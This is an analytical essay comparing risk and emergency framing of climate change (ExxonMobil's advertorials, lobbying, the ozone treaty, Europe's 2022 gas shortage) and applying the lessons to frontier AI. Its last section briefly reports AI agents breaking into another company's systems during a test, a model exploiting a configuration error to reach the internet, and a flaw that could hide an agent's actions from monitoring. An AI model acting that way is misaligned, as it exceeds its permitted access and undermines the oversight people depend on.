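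ExxonMobil at first combined the word "risk" with open doubt. In a 2000 advertorial, it conceded only that climate change "may pose a legitimate long-term risk" and that more research was necessary. When a member of the public asked in the company's 2005 citizenship report why it would not recognise that climate change was real, ExxonMobil replied that it recognised "the risk of climate change and its potential impact". By 2009 the company no longer expressed doubt but still used the word, in an advertorial entitled "Tackling climate risks with technology".

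Supran and Oreskes argue that the word "risk" helped ExxonMobil because it is ambiguous. A risk may never materialise, so readers can take the word to mean that warming itself is uncertain, or only that its effects are. The company rarely explained who would be harmed, how badly or when. It was far more specific about the benefits of energy, which it said lit homes and raised living standards, so readers were comparing definite benefits with a vague danger.

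The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds told new employees in a 1996 training manual to call smoking "a risk factor" but not a proven cause of disease. According to the historian Robert Proctor, this let a company claim in court that it had warned its customers without admitting that its product killed them. Similarly, an ExxonMobil advertorial claimed in 2001 that most people already acknowledged climate change as a long-term risk. If customers already knew about the risk, those who bought petrol anyway would share the blame.

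The company's language also shifted attention from its own products to the people who used them. Adjusted for length, the term "fossil fuel" was about eight times as common in the internal documents as in the advertorials, which instead emphasised consumers, energy demand and efficiency. In one advertorial, the company advised readers to improve their petrol mileage and be smart about using electricity.

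The word counts are strong evidence that the company changed its language, because the advertorials compared all ran in the same newspaper. The contrast with internal documents is weaker evidence, since engineers writing to managers use different words from people writing advertisements. The counts also cannot show that the word "risk" made readers less worried. In Bernauer and McGrath's experiments, the usual message about climate risks did about as well as the alternatives.

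ExxonMobil borrowed the vocabulary of risk without a plan to govern the danger or any limit on the fuel it sold, so this was not riskification in Corry's sense. The finding is good evidence that a company can adopt risk language, sound responsible and keep producing as before, but it does little to show that precaution fails.

ExxonMobil's shift to the language of risk came years before the IPCC first described climate policy as iterative risk management in 2007, so the company did not simply copy the IPCC. Companies may also adopt any vocabulary that has become respectable. Herbert Schmertz, the Mobil executive who pioneered the advertorials, advised businesses to "grab the good words." If scientists and governments had all spoken of an emergency, oil companies might eventually have advertised natural gas as an emergency measure.

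### The company's reply

ExxonMobil spokesman Casey Norton called the study of its risk language "clearly part of a litigation strategy", according to Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*. He said Oreskes had not disclosed financial ties to Sher Edling, a law firm that represents cities and states suing oil companies. He also pointed out that the Rockefeller Family Fund had supported the research while helping finance climate lawsuits.

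Supran and Oreskes answered that Oreskes had billed the firm for 3.5 hours in 2017, for checking a brief's historical accuracy, and had done no other work for it since. They said they had given other legal help without payment and saw no conflict of interest. Readers still have good reason to know about these connections and about the researchers' support for fossil fuel divestment campaigns. But the connections are more relevant to their interpretation of the company's motives than to their counts of how often a word appears. Norton did not dispute the counts in the reported comments.

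ExxonMobil had made more substantial criticisms of an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that the company's advertorials promoted doubt while its internal documents mostly accepted human-caused warming. In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Swarup (2020), a vice president of the company, objected mainly that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until they merged.

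Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, explained that at most 4 per cent of the advertorials took any position on human-caused warming, so a study of that subject could use only a small share of them. They examined 1,448 advertisements, including the ones Swarup had mentioned, and reached the same conclusion for Exxon and Mobil separately. They also revealed that Swarup had cited a critical review without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid the academic who wrote it. Swarup's point about the two companies was reasonable, but the larger sample seems to answer it.

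### How much lobbying mattered

The best-known estimate of what lobbying achieved, by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, concerns Waxman–Markey, the 2009 American cap-and-trade bill that stalled in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. American lobbying reports show how much a company spent but not which side it was on, so Meng and Rode had to work out which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose.

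Meng and Rode used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the United States would adopt a cap-and-trade system. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they compared the odds in this market with movements in share prices. For example, if the odds of a law rise by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 0.5 per cent more than expected, investors seem to think the law would cost the company about 5 per cent of its value. Meng and Rode then compared these estimated gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending.

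Companies that expected losses lobbied more effectively than those that expected gains. Meng and Rode used these results in a model of companies competing to influence Congress. According to UC Santa Barbara, they estimated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. They valued that drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage. Since the drop was 13 percentage points, the estimate implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

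The 13 points are a model estimate, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without lobbying. The method also depends on a small betting market during a financial crisis, when many other things were moving share prices. It covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out private ones such as Koch Industries, a major opponent of climate laws. The lobbying records also omit advertising and donations to think tanks. The true effect could therefore be much larger or smaller.

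Even if the estimate is right, lobbying was only part of the reason the bill failed, since the bill would still have had a 45 per cent chance of failing without lobbying. The study also doesn't show which arguments worked. A senator may have responded to doubts about the science, to a forecast of job losses or to the interests of a coal company in his state.

emLab reports that Meng and Rode suggest giving free emission permits to carefully chosen companies, so that they have less reason to oppose a bill. This might well help a law to pass, though it would do so by reducing the cost to the companies most determined to avoid one.

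### Lawsuits and official reports in 2025 and 2026

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, and many have alleged that the companies deceived the public about climate change. New York City, for example, sued ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and the American Petroleum Institute in 2021 over allegedly misleading advertising. In January 2025 a state judge dismissed the case, partly because the city had argued both that consumers cared about climate change and that the companies had misled them about the role of fossil fuels in causing it. A company can therefore benefit in court from public awareness of a danger, even if it once worked to create doubt about that danger.

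Other courts have let cases continue. The US Supreme Court refused in January 2025 to stop a suit by Honolulu, and Colorado's highest court allowed one by Boulder to proceed that May. In early 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the oil companies' appeal in the Boulder case. The companies argue that state courts have no power to award damages for the effects of worldwide emissions, so a ruling in their favour could end many of the suits without deciding whether anyone was deceived. The Trump administration has supported the companies and sued Hawaii and Michigan in 2025 to try to stop them from filing such cases.

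Campaigners had a partial success in October 2025, when a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers with claims about its plan to become carbon neutral by 2050 and its role in the energy transition. The case concerned recent advertising. The court ordered the company to remove the claims but did not require it to produce less oil or gas.

Congressional investigators also obtained company documents. In April 2024, Democrats on two committees published a report accusing the major oil companies of moving from denial to "doublespeak", publicly supporting climate goals while privately doubting or opposing them. The documents are useful evidence, but the report came from one party, and the investigators complained that the companies had withheld many of the requested records.

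The American government has since used some of the same arguments. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but emphasised the uncertainties and argued that very strict emission cuts could do more harm than good. In September the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

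### Whether emergency language would have been harder to attack

In a 1983 internal report, which Supran and Oreskes quote in their reply to Swarup, Mobil's analysts warned that "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use" might follow if the greenhouse effect became an urgent national concern. Little other evidence from inside the industry shows how a different framing might have worked. The warning supports the hope that alarm leads to restraint, but it was only a prediction, and it was about public concern in general.

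Emergency language would probably have weakened the argument for slower remedies, because someone who accepts that a disaster is close has little reason to wait decades for better technology. But it could also have made doubt about the science more effective, since a claim that survival is at stake needs stronger evidence than a claim about risk. The company could have admitted that the world was warming and still asked for proof of a catastrophe.

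Oil companies were already dismissing warnings as alarmist. In 1980 Mobil complained in a newspaper column that the country suffered from "Chicken Little Syndrome" and that a society without risk was impossible. Supran and Oreskes also found words such as "doomsday", "apocalypse" and "scare" 11 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents. Raymond's remark about the ice age used an old and mostly imaginary alarm to discredit warnings about climate change. Every emergency deadline that passed without an obvious disaster would have given the companies another example of a false alarm.

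The companies also used threat language. Supran and Oreskes describe advertorials that presented binding climate policy as alarmist and dangerous to prosperity, which resembles the defence of a way of life that McLaren and Corry describe. A government that declared a climate emergency might therefore have faced claims of an economic emergency. Some frightened people might also have concluded that it was too late to act, which Lamb and colleagues count as an argument for delay.

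Companies would have had much the same financial reasons to lobby whether senators called warming a risk or an emergency. A coal company that stood to lose 5 per cent of its value from the Waxman–Markey bill would have lost that amount either way.

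## Comparison with the ozone treaty, the 2022 European gas shortage and other global threats

If companies' losses affect policy more than the words politicians use for a danger, governments should be more willing to limit a dangerous product when the limits are cheap, whatever they call the danger. Climate change alone is a poor test of this, because cutting emissions was expensive for most of the time that governments have discussed it. Comparing it with other dangers helps, because both the cost of limiting them and the language used to describe them varied.

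### How governments came to ban CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) traces what followed and asks why the ozone treaty succeeded while the Kyoto Protocol struggled.

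The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was purely speculative. American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half anyway. In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, and the next year the agency banned CFCs in most spray cans. The ban cost little because other propellants already existed.

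European governments thought the evidence too weak to act on. Britain was also protecting Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest CFC producers. When American officials warned in 1985 that ozone levels might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused them of scaremongering.

In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. This "hole" attracted wide public attention. In 1986 an international scientific assessment concluded that growing CFC use would cause large ozone losses, and DuPont backed an international freeze on emissions. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 per cent cut and a European one for a freeze. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

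Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. By the mid-2000s, world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Governments limited a profitable activity and kept to the limits for decades, which counts as costly restraint, though the cost was modest.

### Why the limits suited the United States and DuPont

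Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it paid. The EPA estimated that complying would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165. Even if no other country took part, the benefits would be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so the United States had no reason to free-ride. With the Kyoto Protocol, leading economic studies suggested that the United States would lose even if everyone complied.

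The EPA's figures depend heavily on its assumptions. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate up to 2060, with benefits of about $1,130 billion and costs of $235 billion. Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, largely because the EPA counted deaths over another century and discounted them lightly. The protocol looks worthwhile on either estimate, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figures themselves.

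A cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration before the Montreal meeting. But it came about nine years after the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, so formal analysis cannot explain how American policy began. Sunstein's claim that people sensed they had little to lose from restrictions fits the early period better.

DuPont's reasons are less certain. Sunstein thinks public relations probably played a part, especially as CFCs were not very profitable. The company had also made progress with substitutes and stood to sell them worldwide if other countries restricted CFCs. ICI later reached a similar view of the market, and Britain dropped its opposition. In both cases, the change followed both new scientific findings and new commercial opportunities, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

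The protocol also dealt with countries that might have stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years and a fund to help them switch. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that refused to join would have lost suppliers and customers. Scott Barrett, who predicts that treaties will struggle to enforce deep cuts, puts more weight on these trade measures than Sunstein does. The measures gave even governments that cared little about ozone a reason to join, and they discouraged manufacturers from moving production to non-members.

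Magraw (2008), a lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more it takes to deal with them. This objection strengthens the case that cost explains the difference between the two responses, because replacing the gas in refrigerators is a much smaller job than replacing the fuel in nearly every power station, car and steelworks.

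It is hard to say which framing the ozone treaty supports, because several were present at once. Congress wrote a precautionary law and scientists assessed probabilities, which is riskification. The hole in the Earth's "protective shield" also sounded like a threat to survival, and the president's advisers compared costs and benefits as they would for any budget item. The case shows that treating a danger as a scientific risk can lead to binding limits, but it doesn't show that alarm was unnecessary.

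### What Europe did when the gas ran short

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia cut its pipeline gas deliveries to the European Union by more than half. In *How to Avoid Gas Shortages in the European Union in 2023* (2022), the IEA expected them to fall from 140 billion cubic metres in 2021 to about 60 billion in 2022. European politicians treated the loss as a security emergency, and climate policy was a secondary concern.

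In August 2022, EU governments set a voluntary target of using 15 per cent less gas than the recent five-year average until the end of March 2023. They acted under an emergency clause in the EU treaties that let them bypass the European Parliament's approval. Gas use from August to December fell by 19 per cent, or 41.5 billion cubic metres, according to figures reported by the Polish research institute OSW (2023), about 9 billion more than the target required. The Commission then proposed keeping the target for another year, and ministers agreed.

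Gas demand in 2022 was 55 billion cubic metres, or 13 per cent, lower than in 2021, and the target does not explain most of that fall. The IEA's *Europe’s energy crisis* (2023) estimates what contributed to it, and the table groups these estimates by most likely cause.

| What reduced gas use in 2022 | Billion cubic metres | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less heating needed in buildings | Up to 18 | Mild weather |
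| Lower electricity demand | 14 | Prices, saving and weather |
| Factories producing less | 13 | Prices |
| New wind and solar power | 11 | Policy |
| Lower thermostats, fuel poverty and other fuels in buildings | At least 7 | Prices and public campaigns |
| Factories switching to oil | 7 | Prices |
| Better insulation, new boilers and heat pumps | 3.5 | Policy and prices |

The savings in the table add up to more than 55 billion, mainly because power companies also had to burn extra gas to replace lost nuclear and hydroelectric output. The IEA reports that nuclear generation fell by 16 per cent across Europe and hydropower by 14 per cent. Lower heating needs account for at most about a quarter of the savings, though weather also helped reduce electricity demand.

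Winter figures also suggest that milder weather explains only part of the fall in gas use. From October to March, the need for heating in Europe's OECD countries was 7 per cent lower than in the previous winter, while gas use by homes and smaller businesses fell by 16 per cent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OECD Europe gas demand fell by record level in 2022-23 heating season*. Even if gas use had fallen in proportion to the need for heating, the weather would explain less than half of the drop.

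European wholesale gas prices averaged more than €100 per megawatt-hour in 2022, up from around €20 in a typical year before the crisis. Burning a megawatt-hour of gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an extra €80 had the same effect on the wholesale price as a carbon tax of €400 a tonne. No government has come close to imposing such a tax on heating. The EU's bill for imported gas more than tripled to nearly €400 billion, and governments set aside over €600 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices, according to the think tank Bruegel.

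Much of the reduction in European gas use was not restraint. Russia had cut the supply, so Europeans had to decide only how to share the shortage. Poorer households left their homes cold because they could not pay for heating. Fertiliser companies accounted for nearly half of the gas saved through lower factory output, and some European companies simply imported goods made with gas elsewhere.

The public campaigns asked for a voluntary sacrifice, and people seem to have made a small one. Data from some makers of smart thermostats suggest that users turned down their heating by about 0.6°C on average. High bills also gave them a reason to do this, so the reduction is uncertain evidence that the appeals worked.

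The emergency also led governments to turn to dirtier fuels. Despite years of public alarm about the climate, Germany brought coal plants back into service. It passed a law to speed up terminals for imported liquefied gas and opened the first within ten months of the invasion. The carbon dioxide released per unit of EU electricity rose significantly in 2022 as security of supply became the overriding priority, according to a second commentary in the same series, also called *Europe's energy crisis* (2023). Lower gas use still cut EU emissions by more than 100 million tonnes, and total energy emissions fell by roughly 2.5 per cent.

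Coal's return was brief. EU coal power fell by about a quarter in 2023, while gas use fell by around another 7 per cent and then hardly changed in 2024. The IEA had expected the savings from wind farms, insulation, heat pumps and some factory closures to last, but was less sure about voluntary saving. Governments had also used emergency powers to speed up permits for renewable energy. The lasting benefits came mostly from equipment that kept working after people became less alarmed about the shortage.

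A government's response depends largely on what it is trying to protect. When the goal is to keep homes heated and factories running, coal works as well as wind. Turkish politicians similarly used energy security as an argument against climate policy.

The Netherlands also showed restraint before and during the crisis by limiting production at its Groningen gas field. The decision to phase out the field had helped make the EU more dependent on imports, including Russian ones, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Lessons from the 2022-2023 Energy Crisis* (2025). The Dutch government still kept production near its minimum in 2022, when high gas prices made the limit most costly. Earthquakes under people's homes had given it a concrete local reason to do so.

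### Sears on threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote a dissertation on why states often fail to act on dangers to humanity as a whole. He examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization. The 2024 forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* counts four of them as at least partly successful: those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The six failures include international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, protection of biodiversity and artificial intelligence. The other two concerned climate change, first as global warming and more recently as the climate emergency.

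Sears argued that the great powers decide the outcome because no world government can act for humanity. A leader may see a new weapon as a danger to everyone and support joint limits, or may see it mainly as something a rival could get first. In the second case, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the threat, according to his dissertation abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears*. Sears thought the choice depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed.

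The atomic bomb fits this account well. In 1946 the United States proposed international control, but neither it nor the Soviet Union trusted the other enough to act first. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated before inspections began.

Climate change fits Sears's main argument about great-power rivalry less well. Governments agreed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals. They negotiated the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol in the 1990s, when great-power rivalry was unusually weak, and achieved much less. The US Senate's objections in 1997 were about costs and the exemption of developing countries, though rivalry may explain more of the deadlock since then. Sears's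 point about domestic groups seems more useful here. His evidence on climate change is also thinner, because his three detailed case studies were of atomic energy, biological weapons and AI.

His definition of failure is also a problem. An attempt fails if states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Reducing most global dangers requires the great powers to act together, so saying that attempts fail without great-power agreement comes close to restating the definition. The useful part of the theory is its explanation of why the great powers do not agree, which researchers can check against diplomatic records.

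Some of the successes are also doubtful. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union broke it and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears overlooked the agreement to limit missile defences. With only ten cases, reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the comparison.

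Other scholars explain the failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that every attempt so far has failed, for both nuclear weapons and climate change. They think appeals to human survival conflict with the state system's assumption that it will last indefinitely. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, focuses on nuclear weapons and argues that thinking in terms of national security draws attention away from humanity's survival. Both arguments are plausible for nuclear weapons, but neither explains why the same states gave up CFCs.

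### How dangerous technologies become hard to give up

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to examine why governments adopted nuclear weapons and still have them. When scientists invented the bomb, political leaders did not agree that it endangered humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time more people accepted the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects.

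The article's second argument is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make the damage far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The risk is about 5 per cent over a government's five years in office, but about 63 per cent over a century. Each government may accept its share of the risk, enjoy most of the benefits and leave most of the danger to later generations. Surveys have found that many Americans thought nuclear war could well kill them, yet few named it among the country's biggest problems. American attitudes to climate change are similar.

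Fossil fuels were already entrenched when governments began negotiating over the climate, because countries had built cities, power grids and regional economies around coal and oil. Companies had also used CFCs for more than 40 years before Molina and Rowland's paper, but this did not prevent a ban, because a refrigerator works just as well with another gas. How firmly a technology becomes locked in therefore depends partly on what could replace it.

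The second argument applies less well to climate change, because warming does harm gradually and already causes visible damage. It better describes solar geoengineering, where the chance of a sudden interruption might be small in any one year, so each government would be tempted to carry on.

### What the cases have in common

The table also includes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to cut them by more than 80 per cent over 30 years. The descriptions in the table are rough judgements.

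| Case | Framing | Cost of limits | Main actors | Visibility of harm | Substitutes | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Risk, with some alarm | Low | A few chemical companies | High after 1985 | Available or nearly ready | Almost complete phase-out |
| HFCs | Climate risk | Low | A few chemical companies | Low | Mostly available | Binding cuts under way |
| Carbon dioxide | Mostly risk | High, now falling | Almost everyone | Low at first, rising | Scarce at first, now good for some uses | Partial, with reversals |
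| European gas, 2022 | Security emergency | Very high | 27 governments and millions of users | Immediate | Partial, including coal | Fast cuts, mostly forced |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Threat to humanity and to the nation | Loss of military power | Two great powers | High | None that leaders trusted | None |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Threat to humanity | Low for nuclear powers | A few states | Low | Nuclear weapons | A ban, secretly broken |

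Restraint tracks its cost and the availability of substitutes more closely than how the threat is framed. Governments mostly described both CFCs and carbon dioxide as risks, but the results were very different. Their positions also varied with their interests. Britain was cautious about restricting CFCs but supported climate limits early, while the United States took the opposite positions, even though officials in both countries had broadly similar scientific advice.

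Having few actors probably matters less than having cheap substitutes. Two governments could have settled the future of atomic weapons in 1946 but did not, while millions of Europeans cut their gas use within months when the price rose. But having few producers made the ozone treaty easier to monitor and meant that a few companies could gain a great deal by selling the replacements.

Cheap substitutes result partly from policy, which weakens the case against framing. The 1978 ban on spray cans gave American companies a reason to develop alternatives, and worried consumers had already reduced the market for CFCs. German subsidies later did something similar for solar panels. Alarm about a danger may therefore help most at an early stage, by getting companies to develop replacements before anyone has to accept a large cost.

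Six cases are too few to separate these explanations or show how much each feature contributes. Five features, each rated high or low, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only six rows, which scholars picked because they were well known. A few cases can still refute a general rule. The ozone treaty, for example, refutes the idea that risk language never leads to binding limits.

Comparing two climate measures avoids some of this difficulty. In September 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali agreement on HFCs by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. A month earlier, no Republican had voted for the main climate law, even though it relied on subsidies. Both measures dealt with the same danger, but American chemical companies already made substitutes for HFCs and wanted to export them. Supporters of the agreement also framed it differently, often citing manufacturing jobs, but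 they could do so only because the limits were expected to help American companies.

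## What the climate record implies for restraint on AI

People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to call it a risk or an emergency, much as climate campaigners disagree about climate change. The climate record can help settle this dispute only where the two problems are alike. The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build at great expense.

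### The case for treating AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect risk management to bring more lasting and cooperative policy than threat language. They selected 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the news media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", used counts to find which codes were most common and which appeared together, and then read the passages in context. "Regulation" made up 20 per cent of the labels in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but only 3 per cent in a national security commission's 2019 report, which mentioned China 696 times.

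The coding is good evidence that different parts of the American government talk about AI differently, but it covers only words and does not show what anyone gave up as a result. The claim that risk management lasts longer therefore comes mainly from Corry's theory. The labels also depend on judgement. The two researchers classed a one-sentence 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety as threat language, although its wording is "the risk of extinction".

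Biden's executive order, their main example of risk language, required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Any president can revoke an executive order, and Trump would probably have revoked this one whatever its wording. The case is therefore only weak evidence against risk language, but it does not support the claim that such language makes policy last.

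Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also concede that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. If so, ordinary risk management might produce reporting rules but little that companies would find costly. This may be too pessimistic, since governments used ordinary law to phase out CFCs and, in Britain, to make coal power unprofitable, although substitutes were available in both cases.

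### The case for emergency treatment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should halt all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb data centres that break the ban. Few people go that far. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and until the public supported building it.

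The best argument for treating AI as an emergency is that people might not get a second attempt if they lost control of a very capable system. Iterative risk management works for London's flood defences because the sea rises slowly enough for planners to correct their mistakes.

This objection is strong against trial and error but weaker against risk language in general. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next tier, and nobody could build those in the top tier until adequate safeguards existed. A risk assessment can therefore lead to a ban without anyone declaring an emergency.

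It is hard to decide which tier a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system, so AI companies could dispute every estimate of that risk, as oil companies disputed climate forecasts.

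### How AI differs from climate change

The table compares climate change and AI on features that seem to have affected restraint in other cases. "Evidence" in the last column means that past cases show the feature affecting restraint and that AI clearly has it. "Analogy" means that one of those two claims is mostly a guess. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Restraint on AI should be | Basis |
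|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades | Months or years | Easier to value, harder to organise | Analogy |
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters | A few companies and states, for now | Easier | Evidence, but a modest effect |
| Who gains from continuing | Fuel producers and nearly all energy users | AI companies, investors, users and armed forces | Easier now, harder later | Analogy |
| Measurability | Emissions and warming | Computing power, but not danger | Harder | Analogy |
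| Rivalry between states | Mostly economic | Economic and military | Harder | Evidence from nuclear weapons |
| Visibility of harm | Gradual, now rising | Small incidents, with the worst harms still hypothetical | Slightly easier | Some evidence from 2026 |
| Cheap substitute | Increasingly available | None with the same advantages | Harder | Evidence on substitutes, judgement about AI |

AI develops much faster than treaties do. The first binding emissions limits began to apply 16 years after governments adopted the climate convention. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also complained that politics is slow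 compared with AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay.

If the danger from AI is only years away, disagreement over discount rates is also much less of an obstacle to restraint than it is for climate change. Preventing $100 of damage in ten years is worth about $66 today at Nordhaus's discount rate and $87 at Stern's, proportionally a far smaller gap than over a century. The people who pay for restraint would also largely be the people it protects. But nobody knows whether or when the danger will arrive.

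Having few actors should make limits easier to monitor. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), a newsletter essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, suggests this might make AI a more tractable problem than climate change. It also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, who warn that controlling what companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend preparing society for harmful uses as well. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as a kind of surrender, and the essay argues that people working on AI should not repeat that mistake.

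The same essay argues that restraint on AI is harder to defend than restraint on fossil fuels because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. But people depended on fossil fuels for heat, transport and work, so a fuel tax took money from them the next time they filled the tank. A pause in training new models would leave people with the models they already use, and voters may miss the future benefits less. This political advantage will shrink as businesses come to depend on each new generation of models. Lenders already have a large stake, since companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026).

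Measurement is a problem for any agreement to restrain AI. Inspectors could count chips and estimate how much computing power a company used, but the same amount of computing can produce a safe model or a dangerous one. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. American companies guard the same information. Measurement is easier under the climate convention, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use.

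The most serious difference is probably that the most capable AI has no substitute. Power companies can get the same electricity from solar panels as from coal, and refrigerator makers could get the same cooling from new gases. A company or army that wants the most capable AI can't get the same advantage from a weaker model. Safer designs could become a substitute if they performed as well, so there is reason to pay for research on them early, as German households did for solar power.

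### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic's risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the safeguards the company intends to have before it builds more dangerous models. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company thought it made little sense to stop alone while competitors carried on. Competition best explains the reversal. The reversal is also the clearest evidence from AI that a written risk framework can weaken as the sacrifice it requires gets closer, because the same company made the pledge and withdrew it.

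OpenAI's pauses followed visible incidents. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI paused some training in August. In September it paused training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for release that month.

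Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month and that OpenAI says it carried a real competitive cost. No outsider has measured that cost. The pause may also have partly protected OpenAI's own business, as when a carmaker stops a production line to fix faulty brakes. It still counts as restraint, though OpenAI could end it when it chose. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

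Public appeals to slow down AI, such as Amodei's September essay and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, are like climate targets in that they cost little until someone enforces them. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked at the time whether the companies wanted safety or a strategic retreat.

On 30 November Anthropic went further, announcing that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap”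 on superintelligence* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale research during the delay and expected this to recover part of the lost time.

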